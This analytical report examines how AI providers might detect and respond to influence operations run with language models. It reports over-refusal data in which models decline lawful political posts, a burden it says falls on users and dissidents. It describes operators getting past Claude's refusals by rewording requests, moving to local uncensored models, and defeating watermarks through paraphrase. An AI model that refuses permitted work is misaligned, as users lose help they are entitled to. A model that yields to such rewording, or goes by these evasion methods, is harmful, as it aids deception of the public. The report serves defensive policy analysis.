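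Searching the public internet is the step most likely to distinguish a debate coach from someone running an influence operation. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces six tweets from OpenAI's February 2026 publication. Six different X accounts had posted them, but their text matched one batch of comments from a single ChatGPT account. An investigator won't find a debate coach's comments posted this way if they stay in the classroom.

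OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website that OpenAI's models hadn't written. One article on the site called Germany's government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language. A classifier trained on tariff comments would be unlikely to detect such a clue.

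Having a person read an account's history is the most intrusive of these methods. It is also slow, so a provider can do it for only a few accounts and needs to choose them well in the earlier steps.

### Personas that are too consistent

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, proposed unusual consistency as another sign that an account may be automated, because a person's tone and opinions vary from one discussion to the next.

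Olejnik wrote instructions for eight personas, each with an ideology, a communication style, a tone and a general attitude to other people's posts. One was far-right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Olejnik then had four small AI models write replies as each persona for 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. For each discussion, each model wrote two replies per persona, one to the original post and one to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies, none of which Olejnik posted.

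One of the four models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also acted as the judge and scored how well each reply fit the persona's ideology:

ideology score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence and intensity are each scored from 1 to 5. The marker is 1 if the reply contains a typical theme of that ideology, such as national identity for the far right, and 0 if it doesn't. The total therefore runs from 0.9 to 4.6.

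To measure consistency, Olejnik divided the standard deviation of each persona's scores by their average. The median result was 0.058, which means a persona with an average score of 4 typically varied by only about 0.23 points. But the results ranged from 0.035 to 0.228, with the highest coming from an empathetic and analytical far-right persona. The personas also became more extreme in arguments. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to original posts counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to an opposing comment.

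Olejnik didn't measure human accounts the same way, so the study can't establish that 0.058 is unusually consistent. Someone who has campaigned against wind farms for ten years might well score lower. The judge also scored some of its own replies. All the replies were in English, had a target length of about 300 characters, and came from one kind of debate.

Even if the signal works, it would be more useful to a social media platform than to a provider. It is meant to show that an AI model wrote the posts, which the provider already knows. It also needs many posts from the same persona. The operator in the first example has a hundred fake accounts that post one tariff comment each, so no account would have a second post to compare with the first.

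### How known operations were discovered

| Operation | What led to its discovery | Both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncle Spam | A lead from Meta | Yes |
| GTG-54002, LKM Company | Anthropic's investigations into influence operations in "the region" | Yes |
| GTG-54004, Kenya | A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender on its own platform | No |
| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | No |
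| GTG-84005, Malaysia | Anthropic's internal detections | No |
| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Anthropic's internal detections | No |
| GTG-34001, Iranian institutions | Anthropic's internal investigations | No |
| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | Anthropic's internal investigations | No |
| GTG-84006, MEK | Anthropic's internal investigations | No |
| GTG-84002, United Arab Emirates | Anthropic's internal investigations | No |
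| International Burke Institute | OpenAI's investigation of AI-generated social media posts | No |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Not stated | No |
| Tech and Tariffs | Not stated | No |
| GTG-54009, S2T | Not stated | Yes |

None of these published accounts says that two-sided content triggered the detection.

Providers have a reason to keep their detection triggers secret, since operators could learn to avoid them, so this silence isn't conclusive. But the six operations that Anthropic credits to its own detections and internal investigations all took one side, so two-sided content is very unlikely to have led to their discovery.

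In the Uncle Spam case, OpenAI doesn't say what made Meta suspicious, and Meta may have noticed that the accounts were arguing both sides. In the LKM Company case, Anthropic describes similarity between sites as the sign of coordination. On 11 September 2025, the company's supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different readers. The sites also shared hosting, which helped investigators trace about 70 of them to one Claude account.

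Anthropic classed GTG-54009 as surveillance, so it is not among the 30 influence operations counted earlier. The user was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for S2T, a commercial intelligence firm. Claude also wrote posts for personas meant to pass as supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic thought the user was preparing fake accounts "to work both sides of the conflict". However, it described the personas' account names as part of a synthetic training corpus and didn't conclude that anyone had used them in an operation. Some of the posts may have been test data for the profiling system. The case involved more than 255 invented accounts and matches the suspected signal almost perfectly, but the purpose of the personas is still uncertain.

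### What a provider can't see

Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, want providers to agree not to keep their prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives. But if the provider deletes Monday's pro-tariff comments, nobody can compare them with Thursday's anti-tariff comments, and investigators can't later search the internet for either. The provider could keep only the classifier's scores, but a high score without the text would be poor grounds for a ban.

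Business customers can also have many users behind one account. Suppose a company sells a debate-practice app that runs on Claude, and 500 coaches each use it to write 100 comments. Anthropic would see a single customer requesting 50,000 comments, half on each side. If one of the 500 users were running fake accounts, the app's maker would be better placed than Anthropic to notice. The maker could tag each user's requests with a random identifier, which would let Anthropic tell the users apart without learning their names. That would work only if the maker were honest, and someone running fake accounts could set up the app company themselves.

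AI companies cannot monitor models that run on an operator's own computers. According to OpenAI, the status reports from the user who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister pointed to an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally installed AI models, especially Chinese ones. ChatGPT had refused to plan the campaign, but later status reports suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it.

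Olejnik's experiment suggests that they wouldn't have needed much equipment. All four models were small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware, and the judge found no refusals among the 11,520 replies. One of the four, Gemini Nano, came built into Chrome.

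## How often a flag would be wrong, and what errors cost

Investigators can read only a few accounts in full, so it matters what share of the flagged accounts belong to operators (the flag's precision).

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged account belongs to an operator:

P(operator | flag) = P(flag | operator) × P(operator) ÷ P(flag)

P(operator) is the base rate. P(flag | operator) is the signal's recall, the share of operators it flags. P(flag) is the share of all accounts it flags, rightly or wrongly.

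The numbers here are illustrative because no provider has published the real values. Suppose that 10,000,000 accounts discuss politics with a model and 200 of them run influence operations. Suppose also that 20% of those 200 make two-sided requests at scale (the published cases suggest 13% to 27%), as do 0.5% of all other accounts. A filter for such requests would flag 40 operators and about 50,000 legitimate users, such as coaches, novelists and researchers. Its precision would be 0.08%, or about one operator in every 1,250 flagged accounts.

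An operator is 40 times as likely as anyone else to show this signal, so it is some evidence of misuse. But a random account has only a one in 50,000 chance of belonging to an operator, so an account that shows the signal still has only about a one in 1,250 chance.

The provider could then check the flagged accounts for two features found in published cases. Suppose that 90% of the flagged operators ask for ready-to-post text in the voices of invented people, compared with 2% of the flagged legitimate users. Suppose also that, among the accounts that pass that check, 80% of operators and 0.5% of legitimate users show evidence of concealment, such as an instruction to hide who is behind the posts.

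| Accounts that remain | Operators | Others | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 200 | 9,999,800 | 0.002% | 100% |
| With two-sided requests at scale | 40 | About 50,000 | 0.08% | 20% |
| Also with invented speakers, written for posting | 36 | About 1,000 | 3.5% | 18% |
| Also with evidence of concealment | About 29 | About 5 | 85% | 14% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that an account belongs to an operator start at 1 to 50,000. Each piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among operators divided by how common it is among everyone else. The three ratios are 40, 45 and, for concealment, 160, so the final odds are about 5.8 to 1, a probability of about 85%.

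The filters that give the provider this precision also miss 171 of the 200 operators. The first step excludes 160 of them because they never asked for both sides. If the provider skipped that step and used only the other two features, with the same percentages, it would flag 144 operators and about 1,000 legitimate users, for a recall of 72% and a precision of 13%. In this example, the two-sided filter prevents about 995 wrong flags but misses 115 more operators.

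The final precision also depends heavily on the base rate. It would be 37% with 20 operators instead of 200, and 98% with 2,000. A provider that doesn't know whether it has 20 or 2,000 operators can't know how far to trust its flags, even if it has measured everything else accurately.

### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the three ratios assumes conditional independence. Among legitimate users, those who ask for both sides must be no more likely than others to want invented speakers, and those who want both sides and invented speakers must be no more likely than others to ask for concealment. The same must hold among operators.

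A provider can avoid this assumption by measuring each rate only on accounts that passed the earlier checks. Using a random sample of all users is easier, but would probably make the flag look better than it is. People who want hundreds of texts on both sides of an issue often also want invented speakers, because they are writing a game or simulating a survey.

Suppose that 2% of all legitimate users want text to post in the voices of invented speakers, but 20% of those who make two-sided requests at scale do. Then 10,000 legitimate users would pass the second check instead of 1,000. If 5% of them also showed apparent concealment, like the novelist who wants one villager to pretend to be several, about 500 legitimate users would be flagged along with the 29 operators. Precision would be 5.4% instead of 85%.

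An operator careful enough to avoid one giveaway may also avoid the others, and this overlap mostly affects recall. If only 40% of the 36 operators left evidence of concealment, the provider would find 14 of the original 200. However, finding one account can lead to others, as it might have with the 29 accounts in Bangladesh, so a provider may find a larger share of operations than of accounts.

### What Anthropic's tests measure

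In the election tests from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on the 300 harmful and 300 legitimate prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8% of the time, which works out to one mistake in 600 prompts. Anthropic didn't say whether that mistake was refusing a legitimate request or complying with a harmful one.

Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a user works towards an influence operation step by step, using tactics such as fake personas and deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. The lower scores are understandable, because someone building an operation can ask for harmless-looking pieces one at a time.

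None of these figures shows what share of flags would be correct among real users. Half of the 600 prompts in Anthropic's test were harmful, but in the worked example only one account in 50,000 belongs to an operator. Suppose a detector caught every harmful request and wrongly flagged one legitimate request in 300. On Anthropic's test, it would flag 300 harmful requests and one legitimate one, so 99.7% of its flags would be correct. If each of the 10,000,000 accounts in the example sent one request, the same detector would flag 200 operators and about 33,000 other people, so only 0.6% of its flags would be correct.

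A perfect score on 300 legitimate prompts doesn't rule out such an error rate either. A model that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests would have about a 5% chance of answering all 300. That error rate would affect 100,000 of the accounts in the example, twice as many as the two-sided filter flags.

The tests also measure only the model's responses. Anthropic says deployed models run with additional monitoring, so these scores don't describe the whole system.

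### Bans and appeals

Appeals give some indication of how often a provider makes mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for every kind of ban in the first half of 2026, including 11.4 million banned accounts. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

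| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less accurate or more willing to reverse a ban, but it's impossible to tell which from the totals.

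The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans in that half-year, but more of the bans may have been wrong, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been mistakes. The true figure is probably much lower, because someone with a hundred spam accounts has less reason to appeal than a teacher with one account. But some wrongly banned people surely opened an account with another company instead of appealing.

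Most of these bans probably have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. The totals are also too large to show the effect of a badly designed rule about two-sided requests. If Anthropic banned all 1,000 legitimate users who pass the second check in the worked example, they would make up fewer than one in 11,000 of the bans in the first half of 2026.

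### What a wrong flag costs

If Anthropic bans the debate coach by mistake on the day before a tournament, the coach can log in to the banned account and fill in an appeal form. Anthropic says it will reply as soon as it can, but gives no deadline. Users on its individual plans can still export their data, so the coach wouldn't lose the comments already written, but the students would go to the tournament without the remaining ones. A ban on a debate-practice app could affect 500 coaches this way at once.

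Even a flag that leads only to a review can do harm, because a stranger may read the user's private work. In its investigation of three Iranian propaganda institutions, Anthropic found that the operators repeatedly named their locations, employers and roles in conversation with Claude, which helped to identify them. A review could likewise reveal a journalist's confidential source, or the location of an exile who writes about a hostile government. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing the 50,000 legitimate users flagged at the first step would also take nearly 17,000 hours.

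Providers share information about suspected operations with social media platforms, so a mistake by one company could lead another to investigate the same person. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that people might be mistaken for bots, and that others could discredit them by accusing them of being bots. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of the security firm Blackbird.AI, says that schools have already punished students based on results from AI-text detectors, many of which were false.

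Wrong flags can also harm people who are never flagged. A teacher who hears about the coach's ban might ask for only one side of the next topic, or avoid politics altogether. Vague rules make this more likely because users can't tell what is safe. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reviewed the policies of eight AI companies. Seven had rules on disinformation, but none of the seven both defined it and named the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic had the most detailed definition.

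Nobody has measured how many requests people hold back for this reason. This self-censorship could be the largest harm, because it can affect anyone who discusses politics with a model. If 1% of the legitimate users in the worked example held back, it would affect 100,000 people.

### When a model refuses

A provider also makes a mistake if its model refuses a legitimate request, even when it flags no one. Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, The Future of Free Speech sent eight models the same 64 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, such as transgender athletes, reparations for slavery, and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The researchers asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 of the prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40.

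An answer counted as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, and as an acceptance if the model wrote what the user wanted, even if it added counterarguments. The last column of the table gives results from a smaller February 2024 test of earlier models from three of the companies.

| Model | Arguments accepted | Posts accepted | Posts accepted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | |
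| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the arguments every time but refused about 17 of the 40 requests for posts. The debate coach wants short comments from ordinary people, which are closer to Facebook posts than to a list of arguments, so a cautious model might well refuse the coach too. Some caution is reasonable because a finished post is easier to misuse than a list of arguments. But each prompt asked for one post rather than a hundred, and people are entitled to publish lawful opinions on Facebook.

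The researchers tried each prompt once, in English, and chose the topics by consensus. Providers have since released newer models. The improvement over 2024 is large enough to suggest that companies can reduce refusals considerably when they try.

Which requests the model refuses also matters to someone who wants both sides. In the 2024 test, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt asked for posts both supporting and countering controversial statements, for example that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and were generally willing to support one side of an argument but not the other, according to the passage quoted by Reason. The researchers called their evidence for this pattern anecdotal. The 2025 percentages don't show whether it persists, because a model that accepts 58% of posts might refuse both sides of a few issues or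 one side of many.

If a model writes the case for a tariff but refuses to write the case against it, a debate coach gets half of what the students need. A user who wanted only the case for the tariff would never notice that the model refuses to write the other side.

The difference between countries is larger. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models with requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, so the models weren't simply obeying the law where the user was.

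AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when they refused, then criticised leaders in freer countries without mentioning the policy. The Oversight Board couldn't determine what caused the difference, and warned that a model's explanation of its refusal isn't reliable.

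The experiment didn't include requests for flyers praising the same leaders, so it doesn't compare both sides of one dispute. But it suggests that refusals could particularly burden dissidents, who already face the greatest danger if a reviewer identifies them.

### What a missed operation costs

Most of the operations that providers have caught reached few real people. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI has rated rose above Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. Follower counts can overstate an operation's reach. An X account in the VAGue Focus operation had 17,000 followers, but it had tweeted for three days in 2014 under another name and then fallen silent for almost ten years. OpenAI thought somebody had probably taken it over, and put the operation at the low end of Category 2.

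Operations that get into established media have more impact. Anthropic rated the Russian operation in the Central African Republic Category 4 because a radio station broadcast its material every day and local news outlets carried it. In October 2026, OpenAI gave Bogus Bylines a 4 and Dark Clark a 5, its first ratings at a level it considers high-impact. Huo reports that OpenAI found that campaigns to plant stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts.

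Dark Clark got its high rating by drawing a response from a politician. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event had taken place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. During protests in Bolivia, the group also spread a fake audio clip in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

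These three operations all took one side, and none of the four that wrote for both sides was rated above the low end of Category 3. So a provider that looked only for two-sided requests would have missed the operations with the highest ratings. Four cases are too few to show that writing for both sides limits an operation's reach, but they give no reason to think that doing so increases reach.

A high rating doesn't prove that an operation changed anyone's mind. The articles that Bogus Bylines placed in about a dozen outlets often got few comments or reactions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite a study of the IRA's 2016 Twitter campaign in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the IRA also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which such a study could miss.

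Online engagement can also understate an operation's influence. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that only an estimated 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025. That limits how many people a fake account can reach directly. But internet users there include many journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders, who can pass a false story on by radio or word of mouth. Listeners may then have no way to tell where it came from.

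Banning an operation's account also prevents only part of its harm. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the Dark Clark operators' work, so the operators could have continued without ChatGPT, as A2Z's operators did.

The possibility of AI swarms is the strongest reason to expect greater harm in future. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. The IRA needed staff to write each post and study how people responded, whereas a swarm could test many versions of a message, keep whichever worked best and stay active in a community for years.

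Such a swarm might pose as people from opposing camps for a different reason from Uncle Spam's. The paper describes agents that create a false impression of agreement across party lines. For example, an invented progressive and an invented conservative could give different arguments for the same tariff. A filter that looked for texts both for and against the tariff would miss them, because both texts support it.

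Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect operations to combine people and AI first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility and models supplying volume and translation. In April, Anthropic tested whether its latest models could plan and run a campaign without human prompting. The models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on. With the safeguards removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic concluded that they would still need substantial human direction. Models have improved since then, so influence operations may not keep failing as often as they have.

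### When the evidence is strong enough to act

A provider can compare the two kinds of error with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to an operator. B is the harm that the provider averts if it acts and is right, and C is the cost if it acts and is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit, pB, is greater than the expected cost, (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives:

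p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm and that stopping an operator averts 20. The provider should then ban an account when p, the probability that it belongs to an operator, is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If a needless review by a human investigator counts as 0.05 units of harm, the threshold for a review is 0.05 ÷ 20.05, or 0.25%, assuming that the investigator recognises every operator. If investigators missed half of them, B, the average harm averted by reviewing an operator's account, would be 10 and the threshold would double to 0.5%.

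In the worked example, a two-sided request at scale gives a p of 0.08%, which is too low to justify even a review. Reviewing all 50,000 legitimate users would cost 2,500 units, and stopping the 40 operators would save only 800. The provider would need an automatic check that costs much less than a human review to look for invented speakers in that many accounts.

If the texts are written for posting in the voices of invented speakers, p rises to 3.5%. That easily justifies a review, which would do 50 units of harm and could prevent 720, but not a ban, which would do 1,000 units of harm to the 1,000 legitimate users. If there is also evidence of concealment, p rises to 85%. Mistaken bans would then do 5 units of harm, while bans overall would prevent nearly 580.

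These answers depend on B as much as on the evidence. If B were above 28, the rule would support banning everyone at the second step. If most operations were as ineffective as High Five, B might be only 5, and a ban would need a p of at least 17%. A provider tries to act before the content spreads, so it often has to choose before it knows which kind of operation it has found.

The provider would also do better under this rule if it ignored whether users asked for both sides. Invented speakers and concealment alone give a p of 13%, which is above the threshold for a ban. Banning all of those accounts would prevent 2,880 units of harm and cause 1,000. The net gain would be 1,880, compared with about 570 if the provider also requires two-sided requests. Reviewing the accounts before banning anyone could spare most of the 1,000 legitimate users.

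If the evidence overlaps as in the earlier calculation, the final p is 5.4%, still just above the threshold for a ban. Under the rule, the provider would then ban about 500 legitimate users to stop 29 operators. A provider that finds this unacceptable thinks a wrongful ban does more than 1 unit of harm. If it would accept no more than one wrongful ban for each operator it stopped, C would equal B and it would need a p above 50% before banning anyone.

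## Responses short of refusal

A debate coach may give up after a refusal, but someone running an influence operation has a reason to try again. In several published cases, operators reworded a refused request or finished the work elsewhere.

### What operators did after Claude refused

Anthropic linked the Malaysian platform it calls GTG-84005 to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that sold access to it. The operator passed the platform off as a tool for defensive cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but described it in its own documentation as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform held census data and millions of voter records, and it put each fake X account through a warm-up period to make it look real before use. Its fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets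 and removed any sign of their source.

Claude refused or partly refused the operator's requests several times. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. Each time, the operator negotiated more innocuous wording and kept building towards the same capability. The cover story helped because a real anti-disinformation company would also need software that tracks fake accounts.

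In the Central African Republic case (GTG-04001), a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station set up in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Claude drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". When Claude objected to scoring staff on the politics of their articles, the operator relabelled the criterion and carried on.

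The same operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories that cited anonymous sources. If the new stories left out the names, this refusal achieved much more than the objection to the scoring, because it may have kept someone from being arrested or shot.

In a surveillance case from the same publication, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent. The user then reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

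### Moving to another model

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some operators moved to open-source models once the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, runs uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers instead of relying on Western providers, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* by the security firm Recorded Future. The firm still considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian networks.

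In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write the software for a national phone surveillance platform. The platform ran on a local model, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the platform from working.

The campaign against Japan's prime minister shows that a refusal may delay an operation only briefly. OpenAI says that in mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for a plan that included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. By the end of the month, the user had returned and asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with much the same structure.

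A ban on one service may not affect an operator's social media accounts. Part of the Nine—emdash Line network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, and the Philippine news site Philstar later found it independently.

These cases probably make operators look more persistent than they are. An operator who gives up after a refusal leaves nothing for investigators to find, so nobody knows how many give up.

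### What friction still achieves

A refusal can make an operator's work harder, because moving to a local model means finding the hardware, setting up the software and accepting whatever quality the model provides. That might discourage a lone marketer in Nairobi, but it would hardly hinder the Chinese effort, whose status reports claimed 300 operators in one province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models with downloadable weights.

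The Japanese campaign did badly without ChatGPT. Platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, by the user's count, and none of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. But many operations that used ChatGPT also attracted almost nobody, so the refusal may have had little to do with the campaign's poor results.

There is better evidence that friction exposes operators. OpenAI used the hashtags in the status report to find the campaign's posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. It wouldn't have seen the report if it had closed the account as soon as ChatGPT refused. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left the account open on purpose. Similarly, Huo reports that the updates Dark Clark's operators wrote for their bosses provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

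A provider can refuse the most harmful requests, leave the account open and learn from later requests. But whoever runs the account will continue to get help with everything the model doesn't refuse.

### Giving the arguments as a labelled brief

The model could write a briefing document on the tariff instead of 100 comments by invented people. The document would list the arguments on each side and the kind of person who might make them. A comment in the voice of a steelworker would be replaced by a line such as "A steelworker might say that imports closed the last plant in the county."

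The provider could train the model to do this or add an instruction to certain prompts before the model reads them. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) lists modifying prompts on claude.ai among the company's methods for preventing election misuse, along with auditing API customers and, "in some extreme cases", suspending accounts.

A brief contains everything a voter, a reporter or most debaters need, but it leaves out what some operators most want. A list of arguments about electricity prices would have been nearly useless to the Kenyan operator, who already had the message.

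However, an operator could paste the brief into a small local model and ask for 100 comments. Novelists and people who simulate surveys would be worse off, because they need the voices themselves. The debate coach might also object that students learn more from an angry farmer's comment than from a summary of the farmer's likely views. For these users, the model could write in the invented voices but put a label inside every comment, such as "Practice speaker 12", which a coach can ignore. An operator can delete the labels with a few lines of code, but a user who asks the model to remove them gives the provider some evidence of misuse.

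Nobody has published a test of whether briefs reduce misuse. The Future of Free Speech's 2025 results show only that some models already treat arguments and finished posts differently.

### Asking what the text is for

The model could ask who will read the comments and what names they will be posted under. The coach can answer in one sentence, but an operator can lie just as quickly. The people running the Malaysian platform had a false purpose prepared before anyone asked.

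So a plausible answer should change the provider's estimate very little. Suppose 95% of legitimate users and 90% of operators give one. A plausible answer then multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. An implausible answer, or none, doubles the odds, because 10% of operators and 5% of legitimate users respond that way. In the worked example, that would raise the odds for someone who makes two-sided requests at scale from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 625.

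Asking what the text is for works better when the answer determines what the user gets. If a debate coach says the comments are for practice, the model can label them that way, and the coach loses nothing. Someone running an influence operation who gives the same answer gets text that needs editing before it can be posted, and a later request for profile photographs would be hard to square with a debate class.

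The published cases also suggest that some operators would tell the truth if asked. The Iranian propagandists told Claude where they worked without being asked to prove anything. No provider has reported how often operators answer a direct question truthfully.

An honest user can answer the question in a few seconds, but answering may not feel trivial to someone who writes about a dangerous government. A provider should let people decline to answer without treating that as a violation.

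### Limits on bulk output

Suppose a provider limited each account to 50 political comments a day in the voices of invented people. The coach's request would take two days. If the limit covered all political writing, a researcher who wanted the 3.18 million texts in the IssueBench test would need 174 years.

The limit would inconvenience some operations. One, which OpenAI named "Trolling Stone", defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, a hundred fake accounts would post 2,000 comments a day, and the operator would need 40 accounts with the provider to stay within the limit.

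Some operators already work this way. With 29 accounts, the operator in Bangladesh could still have produced 1,450 comments a day under this limit. But using that many accounts gives investigators more to find, since few honest users open 29.

Volume is also a poor guide to harm. Of the six matching tweets that OpenAI found on X in the Rybar case, one had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. Another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. A limit of 50 comments wouldn't have affected either tweet.

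### Verified access for researchers and newsrooms

Verified access means that a provider checks who a user is and then relaxes its limits for them. Providers have tried it mostly in other fields. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals more permissive safeguards for biology-related work, and OpenAI has a comparable program for cybersecurity. These programs don't show how well verified access would work for political writing.

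In biology, a user's credentials are relevant to the risk because few people need detailed help with pathogens, and those who do usually work in laboratories that already have safety rules. Everyone is entitled to write about politics, so a provider can't reserve the subject for professionals, but it could reasonably set a higher volume limit for verified users.

That would help the researchers who run bias tests and simulated surveys, at least those with employers. It would do less for a freelance reporter, a graduate student in a country the provider doesn't serve, or a volunteer debate coach. Some researchers may also not want to tell a provider that they are testing its model, in case the provider treats their prompts differently.

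Verification could also let in people whom the provider would want to keep out. The Zurich team was from a real university. Two of the people who used Claude to write for Russian state media, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova and an employee of a state-owned outlet, could have passed a check for working journalists. The operation against the Muslim Brotherhood created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation.

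People would also steal or rent verified accounts. Anthropic found a group that offered discounted access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and collected the Anthropic credentials of anyone who signed up. A verified account with a high limit would be more valuable to steal.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves in a new way before each word, and the model favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured half.

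Suppose 70% of the model's words are favoured words, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A 40-word comment would then contain an average of 28 favoured words if the model wrote it and 20 if a person did. About one in 120 human comments of that length would reach 28 by chance, so a platform that used 28 as its threshold and checked a million of them would wrongly flag more than 8,000. A ten-word comment like High Five's is too short to test reliably, because about one in six human comments of that length would contain the seven favoured words expected from the model.

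A watermark is much easier to detect in longer texts. In a 900-word article, the model would produce about 630 favoured words instead of the 450 expected by chance, a difference of 12 standard deviations. A platform could get a similar result by combining 50 short comments, but only if it already suspected that they belonged together.

A watermark would help most against an operator who copies long articles straight from a provider's model. Paraphrasing the text or translating it with another model can destroy the watermark, and operators who run their own models needn't add one. Even a perfect detector would show only that a model wrote the text, not whether the opinion in it was sincere, so it would embarrass a second-language speaker who used ChatGPT to tidy up their real opinion about tariffs.

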